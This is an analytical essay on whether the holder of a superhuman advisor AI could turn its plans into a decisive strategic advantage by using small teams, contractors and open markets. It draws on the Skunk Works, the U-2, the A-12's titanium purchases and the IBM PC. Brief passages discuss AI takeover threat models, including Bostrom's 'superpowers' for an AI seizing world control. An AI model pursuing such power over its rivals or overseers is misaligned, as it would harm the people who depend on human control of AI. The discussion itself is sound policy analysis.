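# Small elite teams, contractors and market purchases as ways around slow institutions for the holder of a superhuman advisor

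## The question and the terms it needs

A superhuman advisor, also called an oracle, is an AI that answers questions better than any human expert but takes no action of its own. Suppose a government, a company or one rich person controls one, and it produces an excellent plan for a vaccine, a power station or a weapon. People still have to carry out the plan. For large projects, most of those people work in ministries, armies or big firms, which are slow. Plans there wait for budgets and signatures, pass from office to office, and often change so much that their designer would not recognise them. If every plan has to go through such institutions, the advisor may be much less useful to its holder than the quality of its answers suggests.

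So the holder has a reason to look for a workaround, a way to avoid the slow institution. The holder can pick a small team and free it from the usual rules, hire contractors, or buy what the plan needs on open markets. Whether these workarounds succeed matters for AI policy as well as management. As pimpale observes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, much thinking about AI policy assumes that an actor with a sufficiently better AI could disempower every opponent. If the AI only gives advice, someone else has to carry that out.

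### Answering, acting and having authority

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts advanced AI systems by what they do with their intelligence. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to part of the book's tenth chapter, gives his definitions. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own, possibly toward aims far in the future. The guide adds that someone who means to keep a genie under strong physical containment may do better to ask it for blueprints, which are what the holder of an advisor gets, instead of actions.

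Bostrom thought that these types do not differ in ultimate capability, because each could more or less imitate the others. An oracle, for example, can explain how to build a genie. But somebody still has to build it, and once it runs, its holder has an AI worker and no longer relies on advice alone. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, lists the six "superpowers" that Bostrom considered most useful to an AI bent on taking control of the world. An advisor can do the strategizing itself, but hacking and economic productivity also require action, and there it can only tell someone else what to do.

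An advisor with no authority over people is in a weak position. An article from the Rotman School of Management contrasts a chief executive, who controls a firm's assets and can credibly commit it to a course, with a consultant, who can do neither. An AI without formal authority is in the same position as the consultant. Organisations may hand over more authority in time. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a journal issue on AI and strategy, proposes a "delegation ladder" for when they will do so, and forecasts that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure, rather than where the reasoning is deepest. On that forecast, even an excellent ten-year plan is at a disadvantage, because nobody can measure its results for years.

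The advisor lacks execution capacity, which its holder has to find. Execution capacity is how much of a plan an actor can get done with its people, money, equipment and authority, so the same answer is worth more to a general with an army than to a professor with a grant.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all rivals together. Bostrom's wording, which a commenter quotes under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), is stronger: "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". How large the lead must be depends on the rivals. The forum wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have been enough to take over the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Slow execution can therefore reduce the holder's lead, since rivals can use the delay to strengthen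 themselves. How much they can gain from it is disputed. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes one view in which rivals invest and imitate until an early lead disappears, and another in which a leader in AI could entrench itself permanently.

A skunkworks is any small unit that a larger organisation frees from its normal rules. The name comes from Skunk Works, the advanced development unit that the aircraft maker Lockheed founded in 1943 under the engineer Kelly Johnson. A skunkworks needs a sponsor, the person or body whose authority and money exempt it from those rules.

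### Davis's objection

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book, the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a matching gain in power. Bostrom had pointed to humans, whose slightly larger and more complex brains gave them command of the planet. Davis answered that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to stand to people as a person stands to a mouse, but Davis asked, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" Elephants have far larger brains than mice, but this gives them little power over mice.

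His second argument was that running faster only saves time. If machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, then A can do everything B can, given ten times as long.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that saving time is the worry. Scientists who thought a million times faster than people would make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour and about 2,700 years in a day. MIRI has the stronger argument here, at least where there are rivals, because a lead over rivals consists largely of time. Davis's elephant example also does little to support his case, because it questions whether a bigger brain is cleverer, and the advisor is already assumed to beat every human expert.

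But MIRI also conceded that if a discovery first requires a massive particle accelerator, the resources to build it may limit progress more than the speed of thought. This objection holds however intelligent the machine is, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have since developed it into a general position. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that many limits on the power of AI systems lie outside those systems, in the habits of users, in organisations and in law, so improving an AI's design cannot remove them. They also doubt the premise of a superhuman advisor, and predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting events such as elections. But even the holder of a perfect forecaster would still face the limits outside the machine.

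### Five kinds of work

How much those limits matter depends on the kinds of work a plan involves. Most large plans involve five kinds, and a plan for a new vaccine involves all of them.

- Deciding: which disease to attack, how much to spend, which of several proposals to back.
- Designing: the vaccine itself, the drawings for the factory, the protocol for the trials. It runs up to the prototype, the first working example of a design.
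- Getting permission: from the regulator, the treasury, the owner of the land, and the heads of whichever departments could block the plan by doing nothing. Clinical trials belong here, because the regulator will not license the vaccine without them.
- Producing: building the factory, training its workers, and making doses by the million.
- Operating: delivering the doses, repairing the machines, replacing the staff who leave.

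An advisor can take over most of the thinking in the first two. In the other three it can improve the plan, but people, machines and officials still take time to do their part. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026), a model of how much human effort remains when AI does the routine part of a job, excludes such work for this reason. Laboratory experiments, shipping and regulatory approval form a separate bottleneck, in addition to the human thinking the job needs. Liang notes that drug trials would take years even if an AI designed the perfect candidate in seconds.

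Deciding also still takes time, since the holder has to understand an answer before staking a fortune on it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats this checking as the ultimate weak link, because even if 99% of execution were automated, the last 1%, essential human oversight, would still delay the whole process.

### What advice alone can save

There is a simple formula for this, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl's name has stuck to since 1967, when he argued about how far extra processors can speed up a computer. Let a project take a total time T, and let f be the share of that time that goes on work the advisor can speed up. If that work runs s times as fast and the rest stays as it was, the project takes (1−f)T for the untouched part and fT/s for the faster part. Dividing the old time by the new gives the overall gain:

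speedup = 1 / ((1−f) + f/s)

As s grows, f/s approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1−f). No advisor can exceed that ceiling unless it also speeds up the rest of the work. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives an example in which f is 20% and the AI is 20 times as fast. The whole job then runs only 1.235 times as fast, against a ceiling of 1.25.

Suppose that deciding and designing take up 30% of a ten-year project, and that getting permission, producing and operating take up the other 70%. Operating time counts only until the plan takes effect. The 30% is illustrative, and real projects vary a good deal.

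| What changes | Time to finish | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 years | 1.00 |
| Deciding and designing go 10 times as fast | 7.3 years | 1.37 |
| Deciding and designing take no time | 7 years | 1.43 |
| No advisor, but a workaround halves the other 70% | 6.5 years | 1.54 |
| Both: instant advice, and the other 70% halved | 3.5 years | 2.86 |
| Instant advice, and the other 70% cut to a fifth | 1.4 years | 7.14 |

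A perfect advisor saves three years out of ten. A very good one, ten times as fast as the people it replaces, saves 2.7 years, so on these numbers improving the advice further gains little. A workaround that halves the other seven years of work saves 3.5 years, more than the perfect advisor does, and requires no AI.

These gains look small beside what a decisive strategic advantage might require. The discussion under KatjaGrace's post includes an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One commenter thought this too strict, since dominating a well-chosen part of the world, such as its armies, might be enough. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold gain would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller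 than the world's militaries. Productivity and time to completion are different quantities, so the ratio between these figures isn't meaningful, but a speedup of 1.43 is still far too small.

Economists describe a similar limit for whole economies. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews a growth model by Jones and Tonetti in which AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas, but growth stays slow because tasks are poor substitutes for one another and the human ones improve slowly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers an AI that rapidly improves at the tasks it already does, while the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks too slowly. People then become the limiting factor and growth slows.

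Amdahl's formula is weak where it assumes that "the rest stays as it was". *Between Spark and Silicon* warns that the equation counts against a faulty extrapolation but leaves broad gains from AI possible. If the AI helps with more stages, f rises, and overlapping stages can shorten the schedule even when the amount of work is the same. A good advisor would presumably use both routes. It could design a product with a tenth of the parts, or find the one permit that makes four others unnecessary. It might also reject the project and propose another that hardly needs a factory. The formula measures only how fast a given plan runs, not the value of choosing a better one. When good plans are plentiful and execution capacity is scarce, a sensible holder would ask for the plan that needs the least execution. It is unclear how far the need for execution can be reduced, and much of the disagreement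 comes from different guesses about this.

### Three workarounds and four positions

Each workaround is aimed at the remaining 70%. A small team with a strong sponsor mainly cuts the time spent on permission and internal coordination. Liang's model gives this some support, because its best team size falls as AI improves, with each person getting more done and coordination becoming a greater burden. But the model covers only cognitive work, not how many people a factory needs. Contractors bring existing workers and equipment, for a price that includes transaction costs, which are the costs of finding, agreeing and enforcing a deal with an outside party. Open-market purchases avoid even the negotiation, but a large buyer's own orders move the price, an effect called market impact.

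Four positions compete over whether this is enough.

- A small hand-picked team with superhuman advice and a sponsor's protection can carry out the plans that matter most.
- Whatever such a team lacks, the holder can hire from contractors or buy on open markets, without building a large organisation.
- Small teams are fast only because large institutions stand behind them with suppliers, trained people and legal authority, so the holder cannot do without those institutions (the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky fought over a close relative of this claim in 2008).
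- Human labour remains the limit however the holder organises it, so advice will not yield a decisive strategic advantage until AI workers carry out the plans as well.

The positions differ on four questions of fact. The first is what made the famous small teams fast. If it was the people, a holder with money can perhaps hire similar ones, but if it was a sponsor's power to waive the rules, that is much harder to obtain. The second is how many people production and upkeep take once the prototype works. The third is how much anyone can buy before prices rise, sellers grow wary and governments step in, and the contractor-and-market position depends heavily on the answer. The fourth is how long a small project can stay both secret and legal, which matters because all of the workarounds take time.

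## The case that a small hand-picked team is enough

The argument that a small team with superhuman advice can carry out the most important plans rests largely on the record of the Skunk Works and on what its leaders wrote about it. Ben Rich succeeded Kelly Johnson as head of the unit. In *Clarence Leonard (Kelly) Johnson*, Rich (1995) quotes Johnson's description of it as "a concentration of a few good people" who develop and produce new products by the simplest methods possible. Johnson thought others could use these methods too. He explained them to anyone who asked, and complained that other companies very seldom followed them.

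Good Science Project's *Managing Lockheed's Skunk Works* (2024) collects long passages from Johnson's autobiography, in which he gives two reasons for keeping a team small. He wanted the designer and the mechanic to deal with each other directly, but as Lockheed grew, it put administration and purchasing departments between them, which caused delays. He also thought that large groups design worse aircraft. When people who are not doing the job review it, he wrote, "Nothing very stupid will result, but nothing brilliant either." This second reason matters to anyone with a superhuman advisor, because the advisor's best plans may well look odd to a committee.

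### The XP-80

In 1943 the US Army's air service urgently wanted a jet fighter because it had heard that Germany had flown one. On 8 June, Kelly Johnson of Lockheed promised a prototype, the XP-80, within 180 days and asked when the contract would arrive. The general in command of Wright Field, the Army's base in Dayton, Ohio, told him that he would have a letter of intent by 1:30 that afternoon. The 180 days would start at two o'clock, when a plane left for Lockheed in Burbank, California.

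Lockheed's president, Robert Gross, was not encouraging. The company was already building about 28 aircraft a day and had few people, few machines and almost no room to spare. He let Johnson go ahead, provided that Johnson found his own engineers, production workers and space. Johnson set up crates next to the wind tunnel and stretched a circus tent over the top. He bought out a small local machine shop for its tools. He recruited 22 engineers he had worked with and trusted, and gave the group its own purchasing department so that it would not have to wait for the main plant's. Rich adds 103 shop mechanics, which brings the team to about 126 people, including Johnson.

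Nine days after the go-ahead, a colonel and a major came to inspect a mock-up. Johnson recalled that only six people from the military took part in the project, that they gave approval to proceed the same night, and that the guns, radio, wheels and tyres the government had to supply arrived six days later. The team had to redesign and retest some parts that were hard to weld, but it delivered the aircraft on day 143, and the XP-80 first flew on 8 January 1944. A larger version, for a new General Electric engine, took 132 days.

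Accounts of the deadline disagree. Rich says the promise was ninety days, but also that the team finished 37 days early, which fits only a promise of 180. Lockheed Martin's *The Skunk Works Legacy* says the team finished seven days early, which implies 150. Johnson's own figure of 180 seems the safest. Lockheed Martin also dates the formal contract to 16 October 1943, four months after work began, so Johnson brought home only a letter in June. If he had waited for the contract and the work had then taken just as long, the project would have taken about nine months instead of under five.

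### The U-2

Johnson's best-known small project was a very light reconnaissance aircraft that could photograph the Soviet Union from 70,000 feet. He offered it to the Air Force in 1954, but the Air Force turned it down as too unusual. Two scientific advisers, Edwin Land and James Killian, then took the idea to President Eisenhower. Eisenhower approved the aircraft on condition that it stay clear of the Defense Department's bureaucracy and the rivalries among the services, according to Killian's memory of the meeting, quoted in the CIA's internal history of the programme, *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992). The CIA would run the project, and the Air Force would help.

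Most of the dates below come from that history, mainly its chapter *Developing the U-2*, which the CIA released in a fuller version in 2013. The date of the design freeze comes from Dean (2026), *Kelly Johnson, Skunk Works And The Days When America Did The Biggest Things*, and the size of the cheque from Richelson (2013), *The Secret History of the U-2 — and Area 51*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November 1954 | Eisenhower gives the go-ahead |
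| 29 November to 3 December | Johnson assembles 25 engineers |
| 10 December | Johnson freezes the basic design |
| 22 December | The CIA and Lockheed sign a letter contract |
| 21 February 1955 | Richard Bissell, who runs the project for the CIA, posts a cheque for $1.25 million to Johnson's home |
| 2 March | The two sides sign the formal contract |
| 25 July | The first aircraft is ready to go to the test site in Nevada |
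| 1 August | It leaves the ground by accident during a taxi test |
| 4 August | First planned flight |
| 8 August | Official first flight, with guests |

Johnson had promised a first flight by 2 August. He met that deadline if the accidental flight counts, and otherwise missed it by two days. Either way, he took a little over eight months. According to *Unlimited Horizons*, a NASA history of the U-2, Bell planned to have a prototype of the X-16, the rival that the Air Force preferred, 18 months after its contract. The difference is large, even though it compares a result with a plan and Johnson had some advantage because he adapted the fuselage and tooling of a fighter he had already designed.

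The contract allowed $22.5 million for 20 aircraft, with the Air Force supplying the engines. The final price, including a profit of almost $2 million, was $18,977,597, about 16% less and under $1 million per aircraft. (Stories about what Lockheed did with the savings vary, from five extra aircraft to six, and from $2 million returned to $5 million left over.)

*Developing the U-2* reports that Johnson started with 25 engineers and that the project staff later grew to 81 in all. Those figures are from different dates, so they shouldn't be combined into a team of 81 with 25 engineers. Smithsonian Magazine's *That New Black Magic* gives about 50 engineers for the detailed design, which may be a count from between those dates. The 81 also leave out the people at other firms who made the engines, cameras and pressure suits. Even so, 81 people is a very small group for a new aircraft.

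The engineers started at 45 hours a week and soon went up to 65, and Dean says the real figure was closer to 100 once the project was fully running. At 65 hours, 81 people put in as much time as about 130 people on a 40-hour week. The XP-80 team had worked ten hours a day, six days a week, according to Lockheed Martin's *The P-80 Redefines Fast* (2020). These long hours must account for part of the speed, though none of Johnson's rules covers them.

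### What the fourteen rules remove

Johnson wrote his rules from experience and kept adding to them. When Rich joined the U-2 project in December 1954, a colleague handed him ten. *Skunk Works Lessons Learned* (Nicolai, 1997) lists the eventual fourteen and gives a reason for each. Nicolai worked at the Skunk Works, so he is not neutral, but his reasons make it fairly clear that most of the rules worked by removing something an ordinary military project has to wait for. The rules are shortened here, with Johnson's numbers in brackets.

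| What goes | The rules |
|---|---|
| Approvals | The manager has almost complete control and reports to a division president or higher (1). The customer's project office is small and strong too (2). Drawings are simple and easy to change (4). The contractor takes more than the usual responsibility for choosing suppliers (7). Money arrives on time (11). |
| Reports | There are few reports, but a thorough record of important work (5). A monthly cost review includes a forecast to the end of the project (6). Customer and contractor trust each other and talk daily, which saves correspondence (12). |
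| Inspections | Suppliers do more of the basic inspection, and nobody duplicates it (8). The contractor tests its own aircraft in flight (9). |
| Detailed specifications | Both sides agree on the specification before the contract, including which military standards the aircraft will not meet, and why (10). |
| Outsiders and extra staff | The project uses a small number of good people, 10 to 25% of the normal number (3). It strictly controls access by outsiders (13). Pay does not depend on how many people someone supervises (14). |

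The rules on approvals probably save the most time. Bissell thought that under the Air Force, every design change on the U-2 would have gone to Wright Field, a couple of laboratories, the budget office and the regulations office. Johnson telephoned Bissell instead. If a project needs fifty decisions, one after another, and each takes a week, it spends almost a year waiting. At half a day each, the same decisions take five weeks. Real decisions overlap, so the saving is smaller, but it doesn't require anybody to work faster.

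Johnson also kept his engineers within 50 feet of the assembly line. When a part caused trouble, the mechanics gathered round the drafting table, and somebody pencilled the correction onto the drawing. According to *Developing the U-2*, this let the engineers fix problems in hours instead of the days or weeks it might otherwise have taken. Rich remembered designers on a later aircraft spending at least a third of their day on the shop floor. Purchasing had to be close by for similar reasons, but Johnson did not let engineers do the buying. Dean explains that engineers want the perfect part even when a cheaper one would do, and that suppliers are happy to sell it to them.

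Reports shrank as well. Bissell received about five pages a month, and estimated that the Air Force's version would have been an inch thick.

The best evidence on inspections comes from outside the Skunk Works. Another Lockheed division was building the Agena-D, a space vehicle that was only 13.6% reliable, and the company sent Johnson to rescue it. He found 1,206 people in quality control. At one supplier, Lockheed had 40 people inspecting, coordinating and reporting on an instrument that 35 people were building. Johnson rang the head of the supplier and handed responsibility for it back to him. By Johnson's account, quality control shrank to 69 people, the project needed 350 drawings instead of the planned 3,900, and it finished in nine months, half the scheduled time. Rich noted that the first twelve test firings had failed and that, "coincidentally or not", the thirteenth succeeded after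 the reorganisation.

This is stronger evidence than the XP-80, because it compares the same company and the same product with and without the rules. However, Johnson was evaluating his own work, and the team would have learned something from watching twelve rockets fail, whoever was in charge.

An ordinary military specification tells the contractor in detail how to build the aircraft. For the U-2, the CIA gave Lockheed a 35-page "performance specification", which set out what the aircraft had to do and left the method to Johnson. A contractor needs permission to depart from a prescribed method, so a short specification also reduces the number of approvals. Keeping specifications this short is hard. Nicolai reports that the one for the TR-1, a 1979 version of the U-2, ran to 91 pages, which he blames on bureaucracy. He approves of the single-page specification for a 1994 drone, which called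 for the best altitude, endurance and radar signature obtainable at $10 million per aircraft.

Keeping outsiders away is partly about secrecy, but Nicolai recommends it even when secrecy isn't required, to keep costs down, because someone has to stop work to answer visitors' questions. By Johnson's count, the CIA and the Air Force together never had more than six representatives on the U-2 and its successor, the SR-71. Rule 14 addresses a slower kind of growth, in which managers hire because most companies pay them more for supervising more people. Johnson said he gave raises to whoever supervised least.

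### How far talent explains the small numbers

Nicolai presents the rule about using 10 to 25% of the normal number of people partly as a rule about talent. He argues that a small share of any organisation does most of the work, and that it is not uncommon for a small group of designers to produce three times as many drawings as the average.

The threefold productivity that Nicolai cites is not enough to get a team down to Johnson's figure. On a project that would normally need 100 average people, 25 people who each work three times as fast can do 75% of the work in the same time, so the other 25% has to be cut. With ten people, 70% has to be cut. Most of the saving at the bottom of Johnson's range therefore comes from cutting work, not from doing it faster.

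Some of that work is keeping colleagues informed. A hundred people form 4,950 possible pairs and 25 people form 300, so a small group has far fewer conversations to keep up, even if its members talk constantly. Johnson thought this let his people follow the whole aircraft as well as their own part.

But the work that disappears includes checks, and organisations have checks because people make mistakes. A unit that drops them needs people who make few mistakes or notice them early. The Skunk Works relied heavily on Johnson for this. Rich recalled telling him that a shock wave would hit the tail of an aircraft, and Johnson replying that the temperature there would be six hundred degrees. Rich then spent two hours with a calculator and got 614. A team that can consult someone like that can skip many reviews.

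### From Johnson to an advisor

The first three steps below come from Johnson, Rich and Nicolai, who were writing about people, not AI. The other three extend their argument to a superhuman advisor and don't have the same authority.

1. A small unit with full control of its project can build a new machine in much less than the usual time.
2. It saves the time by waiting for fewer decisions and by dropping work that adds little.
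3. It needs unusually capable people to do this well.
4. Such people are scarce, which limits how many small teams can succeed, and in which fields.
5. A superhuman advisor can provide much of what the scarcest of them provide.
6. A small team with such an advisor would therefore succeed more often, and in more fields, than the Skunk Works did.

Step 4 is the shakiest. Johnson himself said there were few successful imitators mainly because companies refused to give one person so much authority. If authority is scarcer than talent, expert advice helps less. Step 5 looks much safer, since the advisor is by definition better than every human expert, and we can say fairly concretely what its advice would replace.

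An advisor could help choose the people. Johnson picked engineers he had worked with, and he had been at Lockheed for ten years by the time of the XP-80. A newcomer with money has no such colleagues to pick from, but an advisor could judge strangers from their drawings, papers or code, and could work out which combination of skills a project needs before anyone is hired. It could not make those people join, whereas Johnson was able to pull engineers off other Lockheed projects for the U-2 without telling their supervisors why.

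The advisor seems likely to help a small team most by supplying expertise it lacks. A team of 25 cannot include a specialist in everything, and Rich himself came to the U-2 because Johnson needed to borrow a thermodynamicist. The stealth aircraft that the unit developed after Johnson retired is a stronger example. It began with a paper by a Russian radar expert, Pyotr Ufimtsev, which gave a way to calculate how a surface reflects radar. The paper had been out for nine years when Denys Overholser, a mathematician at the Skunk Works, read it and saw how it applied to aircraft design. An advisor that had read everything could have pointed this out as soon as the paper appeared. Johnson, by then a consultant, dismissed the resulting calculations as "theoretical claptrap", and a test on a wooden model proved him wrong. So the advisor might be useful even to a team with someone as capable as Johnson.

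The advisor could also foresee design errors, which would let an ordinary good team drop the checks that Johnson's team dropped. Suppose a design involves 100 decisions, a mistake in any of them would ruin it, and a good engineer gets each one wrong 1% of the time. The chance of getting all 100 right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the advisor cuts the error rate to 0.1%, the chance rises to about 90%.

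The numbers are invented, and they overstate the case, since engineers can repair most mistakes once they find them. The U-2's engine kept cutting out at high altitude until enough of a better model became available in the spring of 1956, and the programme survived. The people using the equipment find some of the mistakes, as happened on the U-2's first planned flight. Johnson had told the test pilot, Tony LeVier, to land on the front wheels first. LeVier expected the aircraft to bounce, and it did. After several failed attempts, with Johnson radioing instructions from a chase plane and a thunderstorm coming, LeVier put it down on the rear wheel instead and landed almost perfectly. A superhuman advisor would presumably have agreed with LeVier in advance, but if it was wrong, the team would still need someone prepared to ignore it.

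Planning each day's work may matter as much. Nicolai describes weekly reviews of a whole programme, with daily decisions on critical problems. An advisor could redo the plan every morning. If a casting is late, the advisor could work out which job to bring forward, which mechanic is free to do it, and whether the designer can change the part to avoid needing the casting. Johnson did much of this in his head, but he could handle only one question at a time, while the advisor could help every engineer and mechanic at once.

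There is some evidence that the method works in other fields, even without AI. It was used on the Agena-D, which was not an aircraft, and Johnson himself cited the atom bomb and the nuclear submarine as products of unconventional management. Good Science Project finds much the same approach at BBN, the firm that built the early computer network ARPANET. The project leader there, Frank Heart, wanted a very small group in which everyone knew about the whole project, and his teams were about a tenth the size of Johnson's. These are all engineering successes that somebody chose to write about, so they are poor evidence of how often small teams fail, but they make it harder to argue that the method works only for aeroplanes.

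Nicolai's list of what Skunk Works projects have in common sets a narrower limit, since it includes a customer who accepts risk and special methods of management, and production at a low rate and in small quantities. A defender of small teams can accept this and reply that small quantities are sometimes enough. The CIA ordered only 20 U-2s, yet according to the foreword to Pedlow and Welzenbach's history, the first flight over the Soviet Union, in July 1956, immediately made the aircraft the most important source of intelligence on that country. An advisor could look for other plans in which a handful of machines changes what a government knows or can do. If there are many, a small team could achieve a great deal.

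A small team would still have to obtain things it cannot make. Ordinary jet fuel would have boiled away at 70,000 feet, so Shell developed a special fuel for the U-2. An advisor could have written out the formula on the first day, but 25 engineers in Burbank could not have produced several hundred thousand gallons of the fuel.

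## The case that contractors and markets can supply the rest

The Skunk Works got many things from other firms, including Shell's fuel for the U-2. For the A-12, the much faster spy plane that followed the U-2, Pratt & Whitney developed the engines, Perkin-Elmer the main camera, and Minneapolis-Honeywell the navigation system and autopilot, according to *The Oxcart Story*, McIninch's CIA history of the programme. Eastman Kodak built a second camera in case Perkin-Elmer's ran into trouble.

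People who favour contracting think a small team can buy almost everything it needs from contractors and markets except decision-making and design, where the advisor helps most. But large firms also know how to buy things, and they still employ hundreds of thousands of people. Economists have a standard explanation for this, which also suggests what a superhuman advisor might change.

### Why firms exist

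In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the British economist Ronald Coase asked why so many people take instructions from a manager if markets coordinate work so well. His answer was that using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out prices, negotiate, and conclude a separate contract for each deal. An employer replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. But management has costs too, and they rise as a firm grows and its managers lose track of what is going on. So a firm expands until organising one more task inside it costs as much as buying that task from somebody else.

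Coase's rule fits on one line. Let p be the supplier's price, t the transaction cost, c the cost of making the thing in-house, and m the cost of managing the people who make it. Buying is cheaper when

p + t < c + m

Suppose a firm can buy a part for $100 plus $30 in transaction costs, or make it for $90 plus $30 in management costs. The firm makes the part, because $120 is less than $130. If an advisor brings the transaction costs down to $10, buying costs $110, and the firm no longer needs the workshop or its manager.

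Transaction costs are much higher for some purchases than for others. The American economist Oliver Williamson explained why in *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975) and later books. People can't foresee everything (bounded rationality), so every contract has gaps, and some people will exploit them (opportunism). These problems do the most damage when one side has invested in something that is worth little outside the deal (asset specificity). Suppose a supplier builds a press that can shape only one customer's wing panels. The customer can then demand a discount because nobody else wants those panels, and the supplier can demand a higher price if nobody else has such a press. A customer for ordinary bolts can go to another shop. On Williamson's account, firms will tend to buy standard goods and make specialised ones themselves.

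### How advice makes buying cheaper

In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues draw on Coase to argue that AI could very cheaply do the work behind transaction costs, including monitoring whether the other side keeps to the contract. They expect this to significantly shift the boundary between what firms make and what they buy. Most of their chapter is about AI agents that act for a buyer, and they explicitly leave superintelligence aside. But they also count advice as a way to lower transaction costs, and mention evidence that algorithmic help with job applications significantly raised applicants' chances of being hired.

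An advisor could help at each stage of a purchase. Before the team approaches any supplier, the advisor can write the specification. Buyers who don't understand a product tend to leave out something important or prescribe far too much. The CIA's 35-page specification for the U-2 worked because Johnson knew what to do with it. An advisor could write one just as short for a less gifted contractor, and add the tests that the finished product must pass.

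The advisor can then compare the bids, including those that are low because they leave something out. Shahidi and colleagues point out that many markets favour whoever trades more often. An estate agent sells houses every week, while most people buy one perhaps once a decade, and AI could give the occasional buyer the experience of a frequent one. A new team ordering its first turbine is in much the same position as the house buyer. When the turbine arrives, the advisor can choose which parts to test and interpret the results. People still have to make the phone calls, sign the contracts and cut up the samples, but a few of them could do that for many purchases.

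But Coase observed, in a footnote about the telephone, that most inventions lower the cost of managing as well as the cost of using markets, so whether firms shrink depends on which cost falls further. An advisor could lower both, since it can draw up work schedules as well as draft contracts. In the example above, if the advisor also halves the cost of management, from $30 to $15, making the part costs $105 and the firm should keep its workshop after all.

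This is a good reason to doubt that AI will dissolve large companies, but it is less of a problem for a small team that has no workshop. To make the part itself, the team would first have to find a building, order machines and train people, and by then a supplier could have delivered it. A buyer in a hurry therefore often has to choose between buying something and going without it.

Sellers will have AI too. Shahidi and colleagues expect some of them to respond to cleverer buyers by making their prices harder to compare, and they warn that applications and offers that take little effort to produce can flood whoever has to read them. Both effects would reduce the savings. An advisor that is better than any human expert should do well against such tactics, at least until the sellers have one too.

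Williamson's problems are harder to solve. The advisor can foresee more of what might go wrong, so its contracts would have fewer gaps, but suppliers could still be dishonest. Its best answer to asset specificity may be to change the design so that the team needs fewer special parts.

Another advantage of buying, largely unrelated to cost, is that a seller does not have to share the buyer's purpose or even know it. An official who dislikes a plan can delay it for months, whereas a steel merchant sells steel without asking whether the bridge is a good idea. Shahidi and colleagues list wanting to hide one's identity among the ordinary reasons for dealing through an agent.

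### Soviet titanium for an American spy plane

The CIA seems to have taken this about as far as it can go. The skin of the A-12 would exceed 550 degrees Fahrenheit in flight, too hot for aluminium, so Lockheed chose a titanium alloy. American supplies were short and the quality varied. The Aviationist's *Blackbird Beginnings* (2026) reports that the CIA therefore set up shell companies and bought the base metal from the Soviets, who had the largest known reserves and thought it was for pizza ovens.

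The Aviationist gives no source for the story. Ben Rich, who worked on the aircraft, also described purchases through third parties and dummy companies in his 1994 memoir, *Skunk Works*, so the purchase itself is fairly credible. The detail about pizza ovens is less certain, and neither account dates from the time of the purchase.

If the story is right, the Soviet government didn't know who the customer was, and so supplied material for an aircraft built to spy on the Soviet Union. Persuasion could not have achieved that. It helped that the product was raw metal, which the buyer could test on arrival and the Soviet side could supply without understanding aircraft or making any special effort.

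The CIA's experience with its American supplier was nearly the opposite. Lockheed had to reject some 80% of the early deliveries from the Titanium Metals Corporation, which helped delay the aircraft. According to McIninch, the supply became consistently satisfactory only in 1961, when a delegation from CIA headquarters visited the company, explained the programme's purpose and urgency, and "gained their full cooperation". Secrecy had been part of the problem. The industry had not fully worked out how to mill the alloy or control its quality, and the supplier did this difficult new work better once it knew why it mattered.

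A superhuman advisor might have solved the milling problem itself and sent the supplier instructions. The buyer would then have had one less reason to tell the supplier anything, though someone there would still have had to take a stranger's instructions seriously. The two purchases fit Williamson's distinction well. A buyer can hide its purpose from sellers of a standard material, but it may have to confide in anyone who develops something for it.

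### The IBM PC

The IBM PC shows how quickly a team can move if it uses mostly standard parts. By 1980, Apple and others were selling personal computers and IBM had nothing comparable. William Lowe, who ran the company's laboratory in Boca Raton, Florida, told senior management that IBM could not produce one in time by its usual methods. With chairman Frank Cary's support, he picked about a dozen engineers, who built a rough prototype in a month. Don Estridge then took over the project, and IBM announced the PC on 12 August 1981, about a year after approving it.

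IBM normally made its own components and wrote its own software. The Boca Raton group bought most of both:

| Part | Supplier |
|---|---|
| Processor | Intel |
| Disk drives | Tandon |
| Power supply | Zenith |
| Printer | Epson |
| Operating system | Microsoft |

Microsoft had no operating system to sell IBM, so it bought one from a small firm, Seattle Computer Products, for about $75,000 in all and adapted it. IBM and Microsoft each saved a year or more by buying what already existed.

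But the parts were on sale to everybody, and IBM let Microsoft license the operating system to other manufacturers. Rivals could not buy the BIOS, a short program of IBM's own that connects the operating system to the hardware. IBM had published the code, but copyright prevented rivals from copying it. Compaq, a new company in Texas, got round this by having some engineers write down what the BIOS did and others, who had never seen the code, write a program that did the same. It announced its compatible computer in November 1982, 15 months after IBM's, and sold $111 million worth in 1983. Columbia Data Products had brought out a compatible machine even earlier, in June 1982. From 1984, Phoenix Technologies sold a compatible BIOS to any manufacturer, so rivals could then buy all the parts of the computer.

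IBM lost control of the market it had created, and in 2005 it sold its PC business to the Chinese firm Lenovo. Intel and Microsoft did much better, because the companies that cloned IBM's PC needed their products too.

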